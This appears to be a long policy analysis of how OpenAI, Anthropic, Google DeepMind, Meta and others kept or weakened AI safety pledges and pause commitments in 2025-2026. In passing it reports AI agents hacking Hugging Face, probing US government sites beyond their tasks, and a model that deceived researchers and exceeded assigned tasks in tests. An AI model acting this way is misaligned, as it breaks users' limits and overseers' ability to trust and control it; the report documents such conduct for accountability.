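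OpenAI's finances don't settle the question either. The company had a reason to hurry, because its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, even as revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. But both companies were preparing to go public, and Fortune observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

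The incident itself explains the first pause better than any of this. The stricter security targeted the weaknesses that the incident had exposed, and a company whose models had just hacked someone would probably want to fix those weaknesses whatever it had promised. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which had no agreement with the attorneys general like OpenAI's, also paused some training after its own incidents, to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the environments where it tests models.

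### Astra and the Preparedness Framework

The case that written rules slowed a model's development is stronger for Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

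OpenAI had published the rule well in advance, and then did something close to what it required. Astra also had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the incident alone was not an obvious reason to single it out. Explaining the wider slowdown on X, Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just said it would not need a pause on its own most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards.

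OpenAI had a possible way to avoid the framework's requirements. Under a competitor clause in the version published in April 2025, it "may adjust" them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When the clause appeared, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI did not mention the clause when it explained the slowdown in August.

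But the rule left OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company decides whether a model has reached the critical level, and it could have continued if it had used a less cautious standard of proof than "cannot rule out". It made the decision less than three weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, while the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. Without these pressures, it might have interpreted the same test results differently.

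The framework also did not specify what should happen next. OpenAI had said it would update the document before any model reached the critical level, but it had not done so by early September, when Not For Private Gain completed its audit. The group complained that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI had acknowledged in August that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. In May, to comply with the law, it had also published a narrower framework that leaves out the duty to stop developing a critical model.

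It is unclear how much this delayed Astra's release, because OpenAI had not announced a date. Altman said in August that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the training pause would mainly affect later ones. OpenAI released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September, less than five weeks after the announcement. The framework seems fairly likely to have changed how OpenAI developed Astra in August, especially which work could continue and under what security, but the evidence that it delayed the release is weaker.

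### The second training pause

On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had done more on US government websites than they were asked to do. A few hours later it paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

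Publicity seems to have mattered, since the pause came on the day the public heard about the incidents, months after they happened. OpenAI may also have learned more during its review, or found problems that it couldn't fix while training continued. The incidents do not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information, and Altman still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe event the company had seen. Judged by severity alone, it is a little surprising that the lesser incidents led to a pause twice as long as the two-week one in the summer.

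By then the pressure had grown. Employees had resigned, former researchers' warnings had spread widely, and Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the Hugging Face attack. His investigation is hard to separate from the written commitments because he is also one of the two officials who can enforce the restructuring agreements. President Trump applied pressure in the opposite direction, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

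Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause might free some computers to serve customers, which would make caution less of a sacrifice. But nobody has shown that OpenAI used the pause this way, and tighter monitoring also uses computing power.

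Unlike with Astra, OpenAI did not cite a written rule for this pause. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access. Apart from California's, regulators' demands are a poor explanation for why the pause began. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, nearly three weeks after the pause began.

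### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after the pause began, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had released earlier that month. News reports disagreed about whether the decision was final. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release the model, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay.

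OpenAI had expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

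Jain did not say where OpenAI had written the bar down, and OpenAI may not have published it. The critical level that Astra had reached in August concerns what a model can do, such as break into computer systems. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault was that it did something other than what its users had asked for. A company could hold back a model for that under a general commitment to safety, but the published thresholds do not seem to have required it.

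Product quality is an unusually good explanation here. Customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or opens applications without permission, so a company with no safety policy might also have kept such a model back. The commercial loss was also smaller than it would have been a month earlier, because customers had plenty of new models to use. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and, the week before, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

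Public pressure probably also raised the standard for release. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due at the White House and Altman was to open the company's developer conference. A model that misbehaved in public that week would have been very embarrassing. But The Wall Street Journal broke the news before OpenAI confirmed it, so the decision looks less like a planned display of responsibility.

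### How much the committee had to do with it

OpenAI has publicly attributed these decisions to its management and its researchers. Researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. The company did say that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee had known about the earlier security failures, and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions. *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and points out that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for preparedness shortly before the attack.

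The committee may matter more than these accounts suggest. If executives expect it to refuse a model, they have no reason to submit the model, and outsiders will see only a decision by management. The rule that directors may consider only the mission could also have an effect that outsiders don't see, by making it harder for anyone at a board meeting to object that a delay would upset investors. Minutes of those meetings might show this. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether management expected a veto or the company had become more cautious by itself.

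OpenAI disclosed no training pause in the nearly nine months between the agreements and the July incident. During that time the attorneys general had their powers, the committee had its veto, and OpenAI was developing increasingly capable models. If the agreements alone had made the company much more cautious, some sign of it should have appeared before the attack. One or both of Kolter's two delays could be that sign, but nobody can tell without knowing when they happened.

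OpenAI now argues that caution should not depend on one company. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they said the company's pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed that all leading developers show their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds. They did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

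## Did Anthropic's promise to pause hold?

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

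Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. As far as outsiders know, the promise had never stopped a training run or postponed a release. Since then Anthropic has slowed down several times, apparently without any written rule that required it to.

### How the original rule worked

Under the policy, if a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. ASL-3 included a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. If a model passed the threshold during training before these safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause training until they were.

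The promise to pause only works if the tests give enough warning. The 2023 version of the policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin confidently. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

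Anthropic's promise to pause also had an exception based on what other developers did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes how the exception broadened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

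### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the stricter ASL-3 level as a precaution on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model passed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 the same day.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic's plans, outlined seven months earlier, also included slower monitoring of conversations after the fact, a procedure for closing newly discovered ways around the safeguards, and exemptions for trusted users such as safety testers. To protect the model's weights, the company planned to require more than one person's approval for access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

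Anthropic later wrote that it had developed the classifiers to comply with the policy. This is plausible, because classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so few customers would have asked for them. Anthropic could also have declared Opus 4 below the threshold, since the evidence on biological risk was ambiguous, but it chose the more expensive interpretation. However, some other developers have built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might eventually have built its own without the policy.

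Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a government's influence. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so it no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

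Anthropic called the revision minor. Perhaps no AI company could have met the older wording, and Anthropic may have seen the change as a correction. But the timing is what one would expect from a company that can easily amend its own rules. Without the revision, if Anthropic fell short of the old wording, it would have had to delay Opus 4, make a doubtful claim of compliance or release the model in breach of its policy.

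Anthropic has not said that the safeguards changed the release date. They may well have been ready in time, since the company had been preparing them for months. A rule like this can give safety teams a deadline without delaying a product, which is probably what happened here.

### What replaced the pause promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models and divided the policy's safeguards into two columns. One sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other lists recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

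The columns differ most for AI that automates research. In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Under the much stricter industry column, developers should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. That would probably require security around the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic had previously presented this level of security as its own commitment.

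Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals. The company grades itself on these goals but does not consider them hard commitments. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify continuing. Anthropic could therefore report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still continue.

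Anthropic would probably defend such a decision by citing marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other developers' models already create. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 required an outside review only if Anthropic had a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of a top research team, and had removed significant parts of the published report. The reviewer would then judge whether the missing parts changed the conclusions.

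Appendix A contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic aims to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic would also adopt stronger safeguards if it had a clear lead, and it promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

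The new clause reverses the old one on competitors. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if a rival was reckless, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals are careful. The change matters most when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because the old clause would have required it to keep its strict safeguards, while the new one lets it do without them. The condition about a clear lead may also seldom apply, since Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

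### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and RAND considered its highest level of security "currently not possible".

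Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old rule. If passing a threshold would force a company to pause, it has a strong reason to conclude that its model has not passed. A softer rule might produce more honest assessments.

These difficulties are real, but the timing again suited the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It also said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". For a model past the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

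Anthropic gave up less than the dates suggest. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So it kept doing much of the work, but it was no longer obliged to make the full case.

### Was the promise ever binding?

Some critics objected less to the new rules than to how Anthropic had described the old ones. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Job applicants and officials could reasonably conclude that the company would stop if it had to. Williams and Freund think many people read the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

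In Anthropic's defense, the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional. But Anthropic never announced that a rival had triggered the clause. Using it would have meant pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards and pressing the US government to regulate, whereas rewriting the policy required neither.

Williams and Freund offer a better defence of dropping the promise. Anthropic could keep it and pause, keep it and use the competitor clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They think the second option would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk it was adding, and they would rather it be open than have a promise that nobody will keep. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they came to see the Risk Reports and the roadmap as valuable. They were also less worried than other critics about losing the promise, because they already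 thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Still, Anthropic's openness in 2026 does not undo whatever it gained from the earlier impression while people were deciding whether to work for it or how strictly to regulate it. The company also had options between a full promise to pause and no promise. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

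In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification added no commitment.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations so they could fix their systems before similar models became common.

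The policy did not require this restriction. None of its four thresholds covers hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. Earlier versions named cyber operations as a capability Anthropic was assessing, but Williams and Freund noticed that the company removed those references in version 3.0 without explaining why. Anthropic stated in the document it published with the model that the restriction did not stem from the policy.

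Anthropic's most famous act of restraint, the small release of this model, was therefore a judgement made separately from its policy. The company had other reasons to be careful, since it would have received much of the blame for a wave of attacks using the model. The model was also expensive to run, so Anthropic gave up less by limiting its release. The policy may have helped indirectly, by getting staff used to asking before each release whether the safeguards were good enough. But the staff who wrote the policy would probably have asked that anyway.

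### Slowing down without a rule

Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In July the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests.

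Axios noted that Anthropic had not expected to need a pause, so the incidents explain the pause much better than the policy does. Employees may also have helped bring it about. More than 1,100 people at four leading developers, including Amodei, had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary, and some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses.

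Then, in November, Anthropic met the policy's threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If effective scale, which combines computing power with efficiency, normally grows ninefold in a year, at double speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), as much as in two normal years.

In August Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then studied a private version of that report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76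 times in a year instead of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The softer rule may have made this easier to admit, which would fit Williams and Freund's argument. But the admission could also be explained by METR's recent public questioning of the earlier assessment, or by the fact that misleading investors is illegal.

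Under version 2.2, a model that could speed up progress this dramatically would have needed security against theft by state-level attackers, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not provide that security. The rule might not have applied yet, because it depended on what an existing model could do, and Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. But Anthropic had removed the rule less than nine months before it would probably have become a serious constraint.

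The current policy doesn't require a pause at this threshold, but twenty days later Anthropic announced the delay in pre-training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had caused the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. This is close to what the old promise required, except that the old policy set standards in advance and now the company decides in January whether it is satisfied.

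Anthropic also gave up fairly little by delaying. Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research would continue during it, though he thought this a slight underestimate. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also under pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

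Another decision probably cost Anthropic more. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei described the standard as what Anthropic believes such models need and did not attribute it to the policy, although the pause looks like an application of the original if-then rule. The policy requires classifiers only against chemical and biological weapons, and he may have been worried about hacking.

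### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust can object to a weaker version but cannot veto it. The Trust's main power is to elect most of the directors. If it disliked a change, it could eventually elect different ones, though probably not before the change took effect.

The Trust's powers over Risk Reports are newer and more specific. It can ask for outside reviews and approves the reviewers, and since April 2026 it has been entitled to regular briefings. Its power to approve any report that relies on marginal risk could become a real check, because Anthropic would need that argument to continue when the overall danger was unacceptably high.

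So far the Trust has visibly used only its power to appoint directors. Its choices include Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded from the stock market filing that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that it will run Anthropic only once enough of the founders have left. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) argued that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits, but that it also leaves a few people with great power over the company's safety decisions.

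The Trust has never publicly blocked a release or opposed a change to the policy. Anthropic invited METR to carry out its review, and the Trust is not known to have asked for it. The trustees may have influenced decisions privately, but Anthropic publishes no record of their advice.

### Which decisions the policy plausibly changed

The policy has probably influenced what Anthropic's safety staff work on more than what the company releases. Without the policy's ASL-3 standard, the staff might not have built strong classifiers by May 2025, and Anthropic could not later have delayed models over those classifiers' shortcomings. The recent launch delays are therefore the most likely cases of the policy indirectly affecting releases.

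The roadmap seems to direct work in a similar way. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only moderate confidence of meeting this goal by January 2027, but met it in October. By early April it had already met two easier goals, one of which was only to launch some research projects. Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, so finishing early may reflect either hard work or modest goals.

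One roadmap goal could affect Anthropic's next training decision. In October the company planned to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). It will also decide that month whether to start training its delayed model. If Anthropic publishes the framework first and specifies what progress it needs to see, outsiders will be able to compare the decision with a written standard.

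## How well has the industry as a whole kept its pledges?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their safety work than most of their rivals, so their records probably make the industry look better than it is. Two sets of pledges cover many more companies. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Apple, accepted eight voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023. Twenty eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments presented at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

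### Scoring the White House commitments

The companies told the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Much of the wording was vague. For example, the companies said they would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" but did not specify what that would involve.

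*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

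The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared nonpublic information about risks with the government. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, in many cases because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

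A zero for weight security could mean that a company guards its models badly or that it keeps its defences secret. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail would help thieves. Still, for every security indicator, Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had published enough to pass, so the others could probably publish more.

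Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. It earned the points, but it would probably have kept testing without the pledge. To detect an effect, the researchers would have needed scores from before the companies signed, or from similar companies that never signed.

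The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better before they signed. They recommend that companies report publicly on each commitment, partly to clarify whether it changed what the companies did.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

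The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. This is close to Anthropic's old promise to pause, and it has no exception for competition.

But each company chooses its own thresholds and can base them on almost anything, including the safeguards it already has. A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can redefine it. No signatory seems to have publicly cited the Seoul promise as its reason for holding back a model.

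The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise came too late to have much effect on the leading developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023. Google DeepMind dates its own to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, though the company may have prepared it with the summit in mind.

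Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably did matter to them. In 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published policies. Mistral of France and Z.ai of China both signed in Seoul, but neither had a public framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

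Elon Musk's company xAI technically met the deadline by releasing a draft in February 2025, but the draft applied only to models not yet in development. The company finished the framework that August. In the meantime, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and did not publish a safety report for it until several weeks later.

The final xAI framework sets numerical limits, which are rare in these documents, but they are not necessarily strict. One requires a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. xAI also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of the limits to a release decision. So xAI could break one of its limits, admit it and still release the model without contradicting its framework.

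### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. It explained that the release was experimental. A six-page card followed on 16 April, but critics complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller report at the end of April.

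That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It also said it had given the UK AI Security Institute access to the model, but only after the release.

The letter was more convincing about the spirit of the pledges than about their wording. In Seoul, Google had promised to be transparent about how it carried out the commitments, but it had not promised to report on each model by a set date. It had promised the White House a report on every significant new model, also without a deadline. A report published weeks after a release comes too late to help outsiders object beforehand, but it arguably satisfies the wording of both pledges.

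Under Google's defence, a company could call a model experimental and postpone its report for as long as it liked while the public used the model. Google was among the four highest scorers in the White House study, but Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three months before this release.

### Four developers retreat from pausing

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition of its Index. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

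Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the graders share its concerns. The indicators also favour companies that agree with the institute, because companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

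In its most important finding, the Index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. This finding does not depend on the Index's grades, and anyone can check it against the companies' documents. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. The other three cases differ more than this summary suggests.

Google DeepMind weakened its pledge to pause in two steps. In 2024 it wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2025 it wrote only that its response "may involve" doing so, and in September 2025 it removed the language. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still allows a public release only if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. But it requires safeguards against misuse to be ready only for that release, so the company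 can keep training a model and use it internally without them.

Meta changed both the trigger for its commitment and the action it promised to take. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". In April 2026, it replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta now refers readers to a table of measures for the same situation, and the Future of Life Institute found "Develop with Mitigations" there in place of "Stop". That instruction is odd because it applies when Meta has found that it cannot mitigate the risk.

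On the other hand, more models should now count as critical. A model used to reach the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it can be enough that developing it further would substantially contribute to one. Meta also added the risk of losing control of a model. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", which is fair as a description of what it covers. But the new rule is milder than the old one, which was drastic but would rarely have applied.

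Meta announced the change together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the old rule would have restricted the model's release, because Meta doesn't disclose which test results it would consider a sign of dangerous chemical or biological weapons capabilities.

OpenAI's retreat is the hardest to judge. The company originally said it would release only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to release a model with "high" capabilities if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Fortune presented this as a loosening, while OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described "stronger requirements".

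The old rule measured the risk that remained after safeguards, though, while the new levels describe what a model can do before the company adds any, so a "high" model with good safeguards might also have passed the old test. OpenAI still has to halt development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it cited the framework when it slowed work on Astra a month after the Index appeared. OpenAI's competitor clause is a clearer case of weakening.

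The companies have said little in public about the Index. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This may explain part of Mistral's score, but it is a poor reason for having no framework, since Meta wrote one while it was releasing open models. When the previous edition came out, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) received an apparently automated reply from xAI, "Legacy media lies," and a general statement from Google DeepMind about innovating on safety.

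*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, was more favourable to Google. It concluded that the April 2026 version of the framework was an improvement overall, mainly because it added lower thresholds for less severe risks and required better security, but that it still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### How the competitor clauses differ

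OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all leave room to do less if a rival has already created the same danger.

| Developer | What a rival has done | What may change | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI can adjust its own requirements | Overall risk must not rise, OpenAI must announce the change, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
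| Google DeepMind | Released a similarly capable model with few safeguards | Google can treat the added risk from its own model as low | Google's own reviewers must find the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta | Released a model that already enables the same attack | Meta can argue that its model does not "uniquely" enable the attack | Since April 2026, "uniquely" appears in only one of two tests for critical risk |

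OpenAI's use of its clause would be the easiest to notice, because the company would have to announce it. The Decoder also noted the condition about overall risk, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. Google includes the comparison with rivals in its ordinary risk assessment, and Meta includes it in the definition of a threshold, so either company could use the comparison to excuse a release without telling anyone.

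It is unclear whether Meta's framework contains the clause at all. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asked whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack if another model or a small group of human experts could also enable it, a question Meta's text did not settle.

The clauses also differ in how far they would let standards fall. OpenAI's clause requires a developer to stay stricter than its rival, so if two developers both had it, neither could use it to drop to the other's level. Google can accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends if that security would "match or exceed" what others apply to similar models. Several developers with that rule could all settle at the same low level, each using the others to justify it. OpenAI's clause would still allow large cuts to safeguards if the careless rival had hardly any.

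Google DeepMind defends this kind of reasoning by saying that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is a good argument about misuse, because a criminal can switch to another model if one refuses to help. The argument is much weaker for accidents at the developer itself. For example, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the harm would have been just as great if a rival had been equally careless.

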